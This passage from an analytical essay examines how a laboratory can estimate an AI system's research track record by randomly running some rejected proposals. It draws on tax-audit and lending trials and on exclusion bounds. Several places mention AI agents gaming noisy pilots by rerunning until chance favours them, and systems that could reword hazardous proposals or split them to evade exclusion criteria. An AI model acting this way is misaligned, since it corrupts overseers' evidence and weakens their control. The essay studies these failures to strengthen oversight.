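Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, measured that cost for tax audits. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some returns because they look suspicious and others at random, to estimate how much tax people underpay in total. Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. Their method sorts returns into bands by predicted underreporting and samples more heavily from the higher bands. Every return still has a known chance of selection, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator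 applies. They simulated the method on IRS audits from 2006 to 2014, choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

| How the audits were chosen | Tax found | Average error of the estimate (bias) | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest predictions, with a random share | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Bands, best revenue | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% |
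| Bands, less spread | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Entirely random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The best unbiased design brought in about 5% ($2.1 million) less revenue than always auditing the most suspicious returns. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true loss could be smaller. The bigger drawback was lower precision, since the design's estimate varied about twice as much as one from an entirely random sample.

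Because of its extra spread, the unbiased design had a typical total error of about 31%, compared with 19% for the highest-predictions policy, counting both bias and spread. Averaging independent estimates reduces spread but not bias, so the unbiased design would become more accurate than the highest-predictions policy after about four estimates. It would need about 25 to overtake the policy with a random share, which estimated the total from a model. A laboratory that has to make one decision this year might therefore prefer a slightly biased estimate, but one building a record over many years to decide how much autonomy to give the AI system should prefer the unbiased one. It can also reduce the spread with the forecast correction described earlier.

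### Setting the approval probabilities

So far every reject in the running example has had the same chance. When proposals differ in cost, equal chances are wasteful. If the laboratory draws separately for each proposal, the variance of the estimated total is the sum of yᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, where yᵢ is the outcome. Let cᵢ be the cost of running proposal i. Minimising the expected variance for a fixed total cost Σ cᵢpᵢ gives the allocation rule:

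pᵢ is proportional to √(E[yᵢ²] / cᵢ)

If an outcome is either 1 or 0, its expected square equals its predicted chance of success. If two proposals each have a predicted 20% chance of success, but one costs $2,000 and the other costs $200,000, the second costs 100 times as much, so its approval probability should be a tenth as high. For example, if the $2,000 proposal has a 10% chance of running, the $200,000 proposal gets a 1% chance.

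Now suppose that the expensive proposal would be worth ten times as much if it succeeded, and the laboratory wants to estimate total value. Because value is squared, the tenfold difference becomes hundredfold and cancels the hundredfold difference in cost. Both proposals should then get a 10% chance of being run. This raises the expected compute cost of the expensive one from $2,000 to $20,000, but makes the laboratory less likely to miss a rare and valuable success.

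The rule can substantially reduce the standard error for the same budget. Suppose that 500 of the 600 eligible rejected proposals cost $2,000 each and 100 cost $20,000 each, all with a 20% chance of success. A uniform 10% draw costs $300,000 on average and estimates the number of successes with a standard error of 33. With the same average spending, the rule gives each cheap proposal an 18% chance of being run and each expensive one a 6% chance, which lowers the standard error to 28. A uniform draw would need about $405,000 to reach the same standard error.

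Bad predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can make it noisy. If the overseers are sure that a strange proposal will fail, the rule gives it almost no chance of running, so a single unexpected success gets a very large weight. Setting a minimum probability for every eligible reject limits that weight, and Henderson and colleagues used a similar floor. If the laboratory corrects forecasts instead of using raw outcomes, the rule uses the expected squared forecast error in place of the expected squared outcome. The proposals that forecasters are least sure about then get the highest chances of running.

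In a **tie-breaker design**, the overseers score every proposal, approve those above an upper score, refuse those below a lower score, and decide the rest at random. This appeals to overseers because they are least confident about the middle cases anyway. It resembles the payment company's practice of lowering the chance of approval as a transaction looks worse.

In the running example, suppose the 120 highest-scoring rejects would succeed 30% of the time and the other 480 would succeed 17.5% of the time, which keeps the total at 120 successes. Running half of the top 120 takes 60 runs and finds about 18 successes, compared with about 12 from 60 runs drawn at random from all 600 rejects. This is also a good way to find out whether the overseers should lower their threshold a little.

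But the other 480 proposals now have no chance of being run. Even if the laboratory knew the top group's success rate exactly, the rate over all 600 rejects could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. An analyst can extend the trend in success rates to proposals below the threshold, but this assumes the trend continues there, and no data exist to check it. The design is also poorly suited to finding unusual ideas that overseers badly underrate, since those probably have low scores.

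A mixed design gives every rejected proposal some chance of being run. The laboratory could run 40% of the top 120 and 2.5% of the rest, again about 60 runs in total. The standard error for total successes would then be about 58, compared with 33 for the uniform draw. Concentrating runs near the threshold is therefore a poor choice if the main purpose is to measure the AI system's overall track record.

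### What the runs cost

The best available cost estimate for AI-run alignment research comes from an Anthropic project with nine automated alignment researchers (AARs). *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the project took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in compute and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent started from its own research direction, so a direction cost about $2,000.

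At $2,000 per run, the 60 random runs in the example cost $120,000. Twelve of them succeed, so each success costs $10,000. A success among the approved proposals costs $4,000, because half of them work. Running the 300 approved proposals costs $600,000, so the random runs add a fifth to the compute cost.

How much of the $120,000 is a real loss depends on what a success is worth:

- If a success is worth more than $10,000, the random runs pay for themselves, and the laboratory should probably be approving many more proposals outright.
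- If it is worth $6,000, the 12 successes return $72,000, and the estimate costs the remaining $48,000.
- If it is worth less than $4,000, even the approved proposals lose money on average.

The calculation changes if the laboratory can't buy more compute and has good proposals waiting. Running 60 approved proposals would produce 30 successes, while the random runs produce 12, so the laboratory loses 18 successes. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because a sensible laboratory would displace its weakest approved proposals. If those succeed only 35% of the time, the loss is nine. Some of the displaced work may also only be delayed.

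The $2,000 price is low for several reasons. The project trained small models, and each training run took less than two hours. People had chosen the directions, and the agents shared findings and code, so an isolated direction might cost more to develop. Other experiments from 2026 give a wider range:

- Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, limited AI systems to 40 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, for each benchmark task in designing experiments.
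- Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits, plus GPU credits, to answer the central question of an unpublished paper.
- Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts to train a small language model in fewer steps, each using eight H200 chips for up to about eight days.
- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training technique.
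- METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent up to $10,000 a run on a similar contest to train a small model as fast as possible.

The table assumes $3 per GPU-hour where a source gives only hours, and it keeps the example's 20% success rate.

| Type of experiment | Upper cost per run | 60 random runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark task, 40 GPU-hours | $120 | $7,200 | $600 |
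| Alignment direction on small models | $2,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Open-ended paper, six days | $3,000 plus GPUs | $180,000 plus GPUs | $15,000 plus GPUs |
| Training a small model in fewer steps, about 1,500 GPU-hours | $4,600 | $276,000 | $23,000 |
| New training technique, 3,000 GPU-hours | $9,000 | $540,000 | $45,000 |
| Training a small model faster, five days | $10,000 | $600,000 | $50,000 |
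| Pretraining change tested on a frontier model | $1 million or more | $60 million or more | $5 million or more |

The last row reflects METR's warning that someone may have to spend millions of dollars on training before seeing how a new pretraining method affects a frontier model.

A constant 20% success rate is a high estimate for the more ambitious experiments. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the original authors graded two of the agents' papers and rejected both. Neither of the main agents that Owen and Bye tested came close to the human technique it was trying to match. If only 2% of refused proposals of that kind would work, 60 runs at $9,000 each would cost $540,000 and produce about one success.

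Better management would lower some of the bills. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most METR runs, and METR thinks its agents used experiments inefficiently because they had constant access to 32 GPUs. Two prolific human contributors to the same contest, with 25 records between them, each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all of their records, although their own time cost far more. AI systems are also getting better at choosing experiments. Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best human expert with less than half the compute. This would make both random and approved runs cheaper, so random runs would still take the same share of the budget.

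Grading adds to the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a case in which one set of standard tests took up to 1,000 GPU-hours for a model with 13 billion parameters. At $3 per GPU-hour, one outcome label would cost up to $3,000, which can exceed the $2,000 cost of the research direction itself.

Random approval is affordable only if a laboratory can pay for a few dozen runs. A budget of $1 million covers 60 runs at up to about $16,700 each, which is enough for every row of the table except the last, frontier pretraining. There, $1 million pays for one run and $5 million for only five. One success in five runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 4% and 62%, so a laboratory working at that scale has to test something cheaper.

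### Pilots and early stopping

A pilot tests a proposal on a small model or for a short time. When a rejected proposal needs a lot of compute, a pilot is usually the only practical way to give it any chance of being tested. But the outcome label then records only whether the idea worked in a small test, and the result may differ at full scale. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' top ideas with production-scale training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The opposite error is harder to notice, because an idea that helps only large models will fail its pilot and nobody will try it again.

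The laboratory can measure both errors with a second random draw. Suppose a full run costs $200,000 and a pilot costs $2,000. The laboratory runs 60 pilots, of which 12 succeed. It then randomly chooses six of those 12 and four of the 48 that failed for full runs. The ten full runs cost $2 million, compared with $12 million for all 60.

Each full run's weight depends on both draws. Each reject had a one-in-ten chance of a pilot, and each successful pilot had a one-in-two chance of a full run, so a full run after a successful pilot represents 20 rejects. A full run after a failed pilot represents 120. One success among the latter would change the estimate greatly, so the laboratory should treat their results as a rough check on its pilots. But if it never ran a proposal in full after a failed pilot, it would have the selective-labels problem again, this time because of the pilots rather than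 the overseers' decisions.

Pilots are also noisy, and agents can exploit the noise. Owen and Bye found that agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better. When METR reran its agents' solutions, the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. To guard against this, Prime Intellect required eight training runs with fixed random seeds before it accepted a record. A laboratory should budget for such repeats, because without them the result of a low-compute pilot mostly reflects luck and how many times the agent tried.

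Early stopping raises similar problems. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, took the best one after 24 hours, and continued it if it looked promising. The early ranking was a decent guide to the leaders, but some comparisons were wrong. At 24 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 with 3,120 training steps to 3,180 (fewer is better), but Opus 4.8 finished ahead with 3,018 to 3,105. Opus 4.8 ran for a day longer, so the reversal doesn't show which would have won with equal time, but a laboratory that stopped the weaker run at 24 hours would have missed the better final result. Continuing only the best of several attempts also measures how well the luckiest attempt does, rather than a typical one.

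A failed first attempt may be weak evidence against an idea. Prime Intellect found that weaker agents treated their own crashes as evidence against a method, and one agent twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs it had introduced itself. Agents may also stop without being told to. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Giving random and approved proposals the same budget therefore doesn't guarantee that they get the same effort.

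The cleanest result to report is success under the shared stopping rule that the laboratory fixed before the draw. To estimate eventual success, the laboratory can also continue a random share of the runs that the rule would stop. Suppose the first day of a $2,000 run costs $500. After that day, 20 of the 60 runs look promising and continue, and the laboratory also continues eight of the other 40, chosen at random. The total cost is $72,000 instead of $120,000. Each of the eight represents five stopped runs, and each random run represents ten rejects, so a late success among the eight adds 50 to the estimated total. Stopping the other runs makes the estimate less precise, so the savings are worth taking only if late successes are rare.

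## How excluding hazardous proposals biases the track record

The 30% success rate in the running example excludes the 100 proposals that the overseers judged hazardous. A laboratory that quotes 30% as the success rate of everything its AI system proposes is including those 100 proposals, even though it has no outcome data for them.

### Why weighting can't fill the gap

A proposal that can never run has no outcome to weight, whereas a tiny chance of running makes the estimate noisy but not biased. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, call a zero chance a structural failure of overlap and a tiny chance a practical one.

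Collecting more data in the same way would not solve this problem. If the laboratory ran all 600 eligible rejects, it would know their success rate exactly but still know nothing about the excluded 100. After ten years at the same exclusion rate, it would have 1,000 unknown outcomes instead of 100. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size.

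The 60 random runs can represent the 540 eligible rejects that weren't drawn, but not the excluded proposals, which were never in the draw. Applying the 30% success rate to all 1,000 proposals assumes that the excluded ones would succeed just as often, which is a version of the "missing at random" assumption. Manski considers that assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment, and here people chose the exclusions deliberately.

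The standard corrections for selection bias all assume that every case has some chance of a recorded outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this is rarely reasonable when people decide cases by predicting the outcome, because the cases they find easiest to refuse never have recorded outcomes. This is true even if the files contain everything the decision-makers knew. A model can make predictions for such cases only by extrapolating from different ones. In a simulation in the paper, based on calls to a child-protection hotline, call workers always screened out certain cases and were right to do so. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the full set of cases, and testing it on the observed cases alone did not reveal the problem.

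Statisticians usually respond by restricting the estimate to cases with overlap. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) points out that this also makes estimates more stable by avoiding extreme weights. Susmann and colleagues object that the restriction abandons the original question. Both points apply here. A success rate of 30% over 900 proposals is a sound estimate, but it becomes misleading if someone omits "over 900 proposals".

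### How wide the bounds are

A proposal can only succeed or fail, and this limits how wrong the track record can be. Let e be the excluded share and s the success rate over the other proposals. The overall success rate is (1 − e)s plus whatever the excluded proposals add, which is somewhere between nothing and e:

(1 − e)s ≤ overall success rate ≤ (1 − e)s + e

With e = 10% and s = 30%, the overall rate lies between 27% and 37%. The width of the range always equals the excluded share, e. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the same kind of bounds for graded outcomes and shows that narrowing them requires extra information or assumptions.

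The table shows what happens if the overseers exclude more proposals while the eligible rejects keep succeeding 20% of the time.

| Excluded | Eligible rejects | Success rate without the excluded class | Bounds for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 30% | 27% to 37% |
| 300 | 400 | 33% | 23% to 53% |
| 500 | 200 | 38% | 19% to 69% |
| 700 | 0 | 50% | 15% to 85% |

The third column rises from 30% to 50% although the AI system has not improved. As exclusions grow, approved proposals, which succeed more often than the others, make up a larger share of what remains. A laboratory that excluded 100 proposals one year and 300 the next could easily mistake the rise from 30% to 33% for progress. The last row shows the range from before any draw took place. Tie-breaker designs have the same weakness when proposals score low.

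These bounds don't include sampling error, which widens the range in the first row to 22% to 44% with 60 random runs. More random runs would narrow that range towards 27% to 37%, but no further.

The bounds on research value are close to useless. If a breakthrough can be worth 100 ordinary successes, the 100 excluded proposals could add between 0 and 10,000 units of value. By comparison, all 600 eligible rejects in the earlier example with three breakthroughs were worth 417 units in total. If value has no ceiling, the data provide no upper bound.

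Worst-case bounds can also help with proposals that had only a tiny chance of running. Susmann and colleagues let the analyst choose how small a probability to treat as zero. Suppose 20 of the eligible rejects each had a 1% chance of running, and four of them would succeed if run. Weighting gives this part of the total a standard error of about 20 successes, so its 95% interval is nearly 80 successes wide. Treating all 20 outcomes as unknown widens the bounds by only 20.

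Some researchers doubt that such ranges are worth reporting. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped to propose a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954 but later decided that the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, reached a similar verdict on their own data, where the share of good outcomes could have been anywhere from 26% to 86%. Their range was that wide because 60% of their patients had unknown outcomes. A laboratory that excludes 10% of proposals gets a ten-point range, which is narrow enough for many decisions. Even a range too wide to settle a decision is useful, because it shows the laboratory that any firm answer depends on an assumption about the excluded class.

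### Which way the bias runs

Applying the reported success rate to every proposal produces an error equal to the excluded share of proposals multiplied by the difference between the success rate of the other proposals and that of the excluded ones. The laboratory knows the excluded share and the success rate of the other proposals, but not the success rate of the excluded ones.

If the excluded proposals would mostly fail, the reported success rate is too high. This is plausible when proposals are hazardous because the agent was careless, for example when it asks for unrestricted internet access because it hasn't worked out what it needs. If all 100 excluded proposals would fail, the true rate is 27%, not the reported 30%. A lender that bars its worst applicants from random approval biases its results in the same direction.

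The track record may understate how often AI proposals succeed if the more hazardous proposals also tend to be more ambitious. Proposals that give agents more tools or use larger models may be both more dangerous and more likely to find something. If 60 of the 100 excluded proposals would succeed, the true success rate is 33%.

More ambitious proposals can also fail more often but be worth more when they succeed. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 excluded proposals would succeed, but each success would be worth 50 ordinary ones. The true success rate would then be 28%, slightly below the reported 30%. The average value per proposal would be 0.77 ordinary successes, but the average in the record would be 0.30, which understates the value of the AI system's ideas by more than half.

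The direction of the bias is unknown if overseers call proposals hazardous because they dislike them. Suppose they move 200 of the 600 eligible rejects onto the hazard list for this reason. If all 200 would have failed, the remaining 400 contain all 120 successes. Leaving sampling error aside, the reported track record rises to 39%, and the overseers look worse because 30% of the refusals still in the draw now succeed. If the overseers instead remove odd ideas that annoy them, and 80 of those would have succeeded, the remaining 400 contain only 40 successes. The track record falls to 27%, and the overseers look better than they are. Nobody could tell from the outcomes which had happened. The bounds remain correct, at 27% to 57% in the first case and 19% to 49% in the second, but they are much wider than before.

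A model trained on the completed runs could do worse than guessing when it predicts the results of excluded proposals. Schubert and colleagues trained one of their heart-disease models to detect unstable angina, which may not show on an electrocardiogram, using patients whom doctors had sent for invasive testing. They then applied it to untested emergency patients at another hospital. Within 30 days, 34.3% of patients in the lowest-scoring tenth had a serious cardiac event, compared with 5.7% in the highest-scoring tenth. In a simulation of the same mechanism, weighting by the true probability of testing corrected the ranking. But every simulated patient had at least a 5% chance of being tested, whereas an excluded proposal has no chance of running.

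### What a partial record can't justify

For safety, how people use the record matters more than a few points of error in the success rate. A laboratory may see good results and no accidents over several years of randomly approved runs and decide that its AI system no longer needs approval for anything. The system could then carry out hazardous proposals too, even though the record includes none of them.

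Two AI systems could have identical track records even if one system's excluded proposals are harmless and the other's would cause serious damage. Shen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in cardiac-arrest data. Two of their models ranked patients with known outcomes almost equally well, scoring 0.882 and 0.884. For patients with unknown outcomes, one model's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the other's by 5. The model closer to the experts gave much less accurate probabilities for the patients with known outcomes, so a more sensitive test on those patients would have distinguished the two models. No test of completed runs is guaranteed to distinguish two AI systems that differ only in their excluded proposals.

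A clean accident record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. With 360 completed runs and no accidents, the usual 95% upper limit on the accident rate is about 3/360, or 0.8%, but that limit applies only to proposals already judged safe enough to run. If the overseers are good at spotting hazards, they had already excluded the proposals most likely to cause accidents. The outcome label also may not record harm, since an experiment can meet its own success measure and still cause damage.

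Manski lists "wishful extrapolation", which means using untenable assumptions to extrapolate, among the bad habits of policy analysis. Manski instead recommends choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in each possible state of the world. In an invented example, each of the 100 excluded proposals costs $2,000 to run, a success is worth $10,000 and an accident costs $1 million. The laboratory either keeps all 100 barred or lets the AI system run them all.

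- If it keeps them barred, its regret is greatest when all 100 would have succeeded safely. It then misses $1 million of successes, less $200,000 of compute, or $800,000.
- If it lets them run, its regret is greatest when none succeeds and every one causes an accident. It then loses about $100 million.

On these figures, barring hazardous proposals is clearly better than allowing them. Allowing them becomes better only if the laboratory can show that the chance of an accident is below about 0.6% per proposal. Showing that from accident-free experience would take about 500 runs of hazardous proposals, and the exclusion is meant to prevent those runs. The laboratory would need other evidence, such as an understanding of what makes a given proposal dangerous.

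If rejected proposals that were eligible for the random draw do well, the record can support letting the AI system run eligible proposals without approval while people continue to decide which ones are eligible. It would not support letting the AI system decide eligibility too, because the draw never tested that skill. The laboratory would need to keep checking the system, because it may propose different things once it no longer needs approval.

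Automatic screening could make the problem worse if the laboratory kept retraining the screener on its own approvals. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a simple example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. All cases in the example would succeed, but the screener accepts only one of two types and rejects the type that makes up nine in ten cases. If it were trained on complete data, it would favor neither type. But its training data contain only successes from the type it accepts, so retraining increases its bias toward that type as far as the model allows.

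### Partial remedies

Before trying to fill in the missing outcomes for excluded proposals, the laboratory should check whether its decision depends on them. Suppose it is deciding whether overseers should approve the 120 highest-scoring eligible rejects outright. The 100 excluded proposals stay barred either way, so their outcomes don't affect the comparison.

Liu and colleagues use a more general version of this idea for automated decisions. To test an existing rule, they fill in each missing outcome in the way that most favours that rule. If an alternative rule still does better, it does better whatever the missing outcomes are. The method works however people chose the cases, but it requires some observed successes and some observed failures for every recorded type of case. A type of proposal that nobody may run has no observed outcomes, so even this very recent method can't test a rule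 for hazardous research.

A separate hazard panel helps prevent overseers from excluding proposals because they dislike them. The panel sees what a proposal would do and what access it needs, but not its expected benefits or the overseers' verdict. People can only partly separate danger from merit, because a description of the method reveals a lot about both. The panel also has an incentive to be too strict, because people will blame it for an accident but not for a missed discovery. The laboratory can check for this by including proposals the overseers have approved, unmarked, among those the panel reviews. If the panel flags many of them, either the overseers are approving dangerous work or the panel is excluding too much. A blind panel makes exclusions depend less on the overseers' preferences, but it doesn't narrow the bounds on the track record.

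Written exclusion criteria, fixed before the proposals arrive, let an outsider reproduce the excluded class. They also allow fair comparisons over time, because a laboratory that adopts stricter criteria can apply them to earlier years and recalculate those track records. This approach assumes that people can foresee the hazards, so the panel needs the power to override the criteria and must record each use. It also assumes that the AI system doesn't adapt. The work by Valdrighi and colleagues belongs to a field that studies how people change their behaviour in response to the models used to judge them. An AI system trained on past refusals could similarly learn to describe dangerous work in words that the criteria don't catch, which would lower the excluded share without reducing the danger.

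Every laboratory that uses random approval should report the excluded share beside the score, which takes almost no effort. A single line is enough, such as "30% of 900 proposals succeeded; 100 more were too hazardous to run; the overall rate is between 27% and 37%." The main weakness is that the share depends on what counts as one proposal. If the AI system split each of its 900 harmless proposals in two, the excluded share would drop from 10% to about 5%, and the range would narrow by nearly half with no new information. Also reporting the excluded proposals' share of the requested compute would make such splitting easier to notice.

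**Sensitivity analysis** can set a limit for excluded proposals, as it did for refused ones. If the laboratory assumes that excluded proposals would succeed at a rate within ten percentage points of the eligible rejects' 20%, the overall rate lies between 28% and 30%. With 300 excluded, the range is 26% to 32%. These ranges are narrow, but no outcome can confirm the ten-point limit. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

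Working backwards from a decision is more informative. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* does this with loan applications to an Australian bank. A credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and the paper reports how different the unobserved cases would have to be for that gap to vanish, which it calls the breakdown level. Suppose the laboratory requires an overall success rate of 25% before it reduces human checks on eligible proposals. With 100 proposals excluded, the lower bound of 27% already meets the requirement. With 300 excluded, the laboratory has an estimated 230 successes and needs 250, so at least 20 of the excluded proposals, or about 7%, would have to succeed. People who can't agree on a best guess may still agree on whether 7% is plausible. The bank analysis assumed that every recorded type of applicant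 had some chance of an observed outcome. The laboratory can't assume this for hazardous proposals, so it has to compare them with proposals of a different kind.

In some fields, the differences between decision-makers that contraction relies on can also narrow the bounds. In an example from Manski, three clinicians treat similar patients. The first clinician's records put the survival rate between 40% and 70%, the second's between 20% and 60%, and the third's at 50% or more. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 50% and 60%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that differences between decision-makers help tighten bounds of this kind. A laboratory could imitate this by sending proposals at random to hazard panels of unequal strictness, but it shouldn't, because the extra information would come from running proposals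 that a stricter panel would have barred. That amounts to random approval of possibly hazardous work.

Expert estimates don't require running anything. The clinicians' estimates that Shen and colleagues used came from Elmer and colleagues, whose 38 specialists spent 1,032 expert-hours on 1,431 cases, or about 43 minutes per case. At that rate, 100 proposals would take about 72 hours. In 47.9% of cases, the specialists disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was even 1%. As a check, the researchers slipped in 30 patients who had recovered, and the typical estimate for them was in the highest category, above 50%. This shows that specialists recognise a clear recovery, but it is little evidence of their accuracy on the doubtful cases, which had no outcomes to check against. The specialists had also learned to make these estimates without ever seeing such outcomes.

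A laboratory can test its experts somewhat better by also asking them to forecast the outcomes of the eligible rejects and comparing those forecasts with the results of the 60 random runs. It still has to assume that experts who are good at judging harmless proposals are also good at judging hazardous ones. Reporting the lowest and highest forecasts is safer than averaging them. If the most pessimistic expert expects 10 of the 100 excluded proposals to succeed and the most optimistic expects 40, the overall success rate is between 28% and 31%.

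A method that requires fewer resources uses agreement between experts in place of the missing outcomes. Where decision-makers almost always refuse a type of case, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes recording the outcome they presumably expected. For a laboratory, this would mean counting all 100 excluded proposals as failures. This is valid only if people refuse a case because they predict the bad outcome, but overseers exclude a hazardous proposal because they fear the harm it might do, even if it succeeds. In a longer follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) add that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. The 27% obtained by counting the exclusions as failures is acceptable as a lower bound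 but not as an estimate.

**Running a safer reduced version** is the only remedy here that produces new outcomes from the hazardous ideas. The laboratory might use a much smaller model, cut off network access or replace a real target with a simulated one, and the hazard panel would have to clear the new version first. Suppose that 40 of the 100 excluded proposals have a safe version, the laboratory runs 20 of these at random, and eight succeed. If the reduced versions succeed exactly as often as the originals would, 16 of the 40 originals would work. That leaves 60 outcomes unknown and narrows the bounds from 27%–37% to 29%–35%.

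That is a strong assumption, because the dangerous part of a proposal may be the part that makes it work. With an ordinary pilot, the laboratory can check the assumption by running some proposals in full, but it can't do that with hazardous ones. It should therefore record each reduced version as a separate proposal and mark the original's outcome as unknown. The laboratory may still learn whether part of the idea works, and it avoids crediting the AI system with the success of a proposal that was never run.

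## Field trials in lending and card payments

Most lenders never find out how the applicants they refused would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications to the American lending platform LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 became loans. About 46% of the applicants had credit scores below 660, and none of them got a loan. Depending on how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate over all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%.

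A few companies have risked losses to narrow that range. A South African lender asked its staff to reconsider randomly chosen loan applications they had rejected, the online lender Monedo skipped its scoring system for a batch of loans, and the payment company Stripe let through a share of the card payments it would otherwise have blocked.

### A second look at refused borrowers

In 2004 the managers of a large South African lender suspected that their branch staff were too strict. The company made small loans, typically $127 over four months, at an annual rate of 200%, and turned down half of its new applicants. Karlan and Zinman ran an experiment with the lender at eight branches over two months, described in *Expanding Credit Access* (2008).

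Loan officers first assessed each applicant in the usual way, then sorted those they refused into two groups. "Egregious" cases, such as applicants with suspected fraud, heavy debts or a very poor credit history, remained refused. Software gave "marginal" applicants a random chance of approval, 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse scores, and showed the result on the officer's screen. The branch manager then made the final decision. Applicants never learned that chance had played a part.

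| Group | Applicants | Got a loan | Share of loans repaid in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved as usual | 1,405 | 1,405 | 76.4% |
| Marginal, drawn for approval | 325 | 172 | 71.5% |
| Marginal, not drawn | 462 | 7 | not reported |
| Egregious, barred from the draw | 705 | 0 | unknown |

After a charge for staff time, the marginal loans earned the lender about $32 each, compared with $45 for ordinary loans. Karlan and Zinman call these profit figures speculative because they depend on debatable assumptions, but the lender's managers thought $32 was easily enough.

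Loans with so many defaults could make money because the interest rate was high. A borrower who paid on schedule returned 1.47 times the amount borrowed. If 68% of borrowers did so and the rest paid nothing, the lender would still get its money back.

Among applicants with low credit scores, 75.3% of the loans that officers had first refused were repaid in full, against 69.2% of those they had approved outright. Only 85 loans were in the first group, so the difference may be due to chance. The managers had suspected that officers could not tell good borrowers from bad ones among these applicants, and these figures give no sign that they could. The company merged into a bank holding company before it could act on the results.

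### Staff who refused twice

The lender told its staff to follow the computer's decision in every case, but they made only 172 (53%) of the 325 loans the draw assigned. Branch managers' pay depended partly on how their loans performed, and the lender had decided it was impractical to change this for the experiment. Staff therefore had a personal reason to turn down applicants they had already judged a bad risk.

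Staff didn't turn people down at random, either. The applicants who ended up with loans were younger and earned more than the others, although the draw took no account of age or income. The 71.5% repayment rate therefore describes applicants whom staff refused once and accepted on a second look. It probably overstates the share of the whole marginal group that would have repaid.

**Intent-to-treat analysis** deals with part of this problem by comparing everyone the draw assigned to approval with everyone it didn't, whether or not they got a loan. Staff had picked the 172 borrowers for their prospects, so comparing only them with the 462 applicants not assigned to approval would be misleading. The full group of 325 assigned to approval differs from the 462 only by chance, once the analysis allows for the two sets of odds.

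For example, a survey six to twelve months later found that applicants drawn for approval were about 11 percentage points more likely to have a job. Only about half of them had received a loan, so the effect of getting one was roughly twice as large, or 22 points. This estimate assumes that being drawn made no difference to people who didn't get a loan, and it applies only to the kind of applicant staff were willing to accept.

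This works for employment, because everyone either has a job or doesn't, but not for repayment, because an applicant without a loan has nothing to repay. The 153 people whom staff refused a second time therefore have no repayment label, so the experiment still has a smaller selective-labels problem.

Profit falls in between, because a loan that staff don't make earns exactly zero. The average profit across all 325 assigned applicants was about $17. That is a fair estimate of what the lender gains per applicant by asking staff to reconsider a refusal, but the gain from forcing them to approve is unknown. If the 153 loans that staff didn't make had lost more than about $36 each, on an average loan of $162, they would have wiped out the profit on the other 172.

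The data also put bounds on repayment, of the kind that apply to any excluded class. Between 38% and 85% of the 325 applicants drawn would have repaid in full, depending on how many of the 153 whom staff refused would have done so. If the same range holds for the marginal applicants who were not drawn, adding the other groups gives a range of about 47% to 84% for all 2,897 applicants, before sampling error. About 24 points of that range come from barring the egregious cases, and about 13 from staff refusals.

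The barred group contained nearly half of all refusals, partly because officers used their own judgement to decide whom to bar. An officer who disliked the experiment could have kept an applicant out of the draw by choosing the harsher label, and no one could have detected this from the repayment data.

Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, tightened the design in a later trial at First Macro Bank, on the outskirts of Manila. Software scored each applicant from 0 to 100. It refused everyone below 31, approved everyone above 59, and approved those in between with a probability of 60% or 85%. Staff saw only "approve" or "reject", and nobody told them that some decisions were random. The software automatically refused 8% of the applicants who had passed a basic screen, whereas officers in South Africa had barred 24% of applicants.

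Of the 1,272 applicants whom the Manila software assigned to approval, 72% got a loan. Some of the others withdrew, and in some cases staff found errors in the application and entered corrections that changed the verdict. So hiding the draw probably helped, though the comparison is imperfect because the two banks are in different countries.

One account officer found the software's files and altered the random assignments and the application data. The researchers caught this by auditing the share of applicants assigned to approval and comparing the typed data with the handwritten forms. They dropped the officer's branch from the study.

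### Random loans at Monedo

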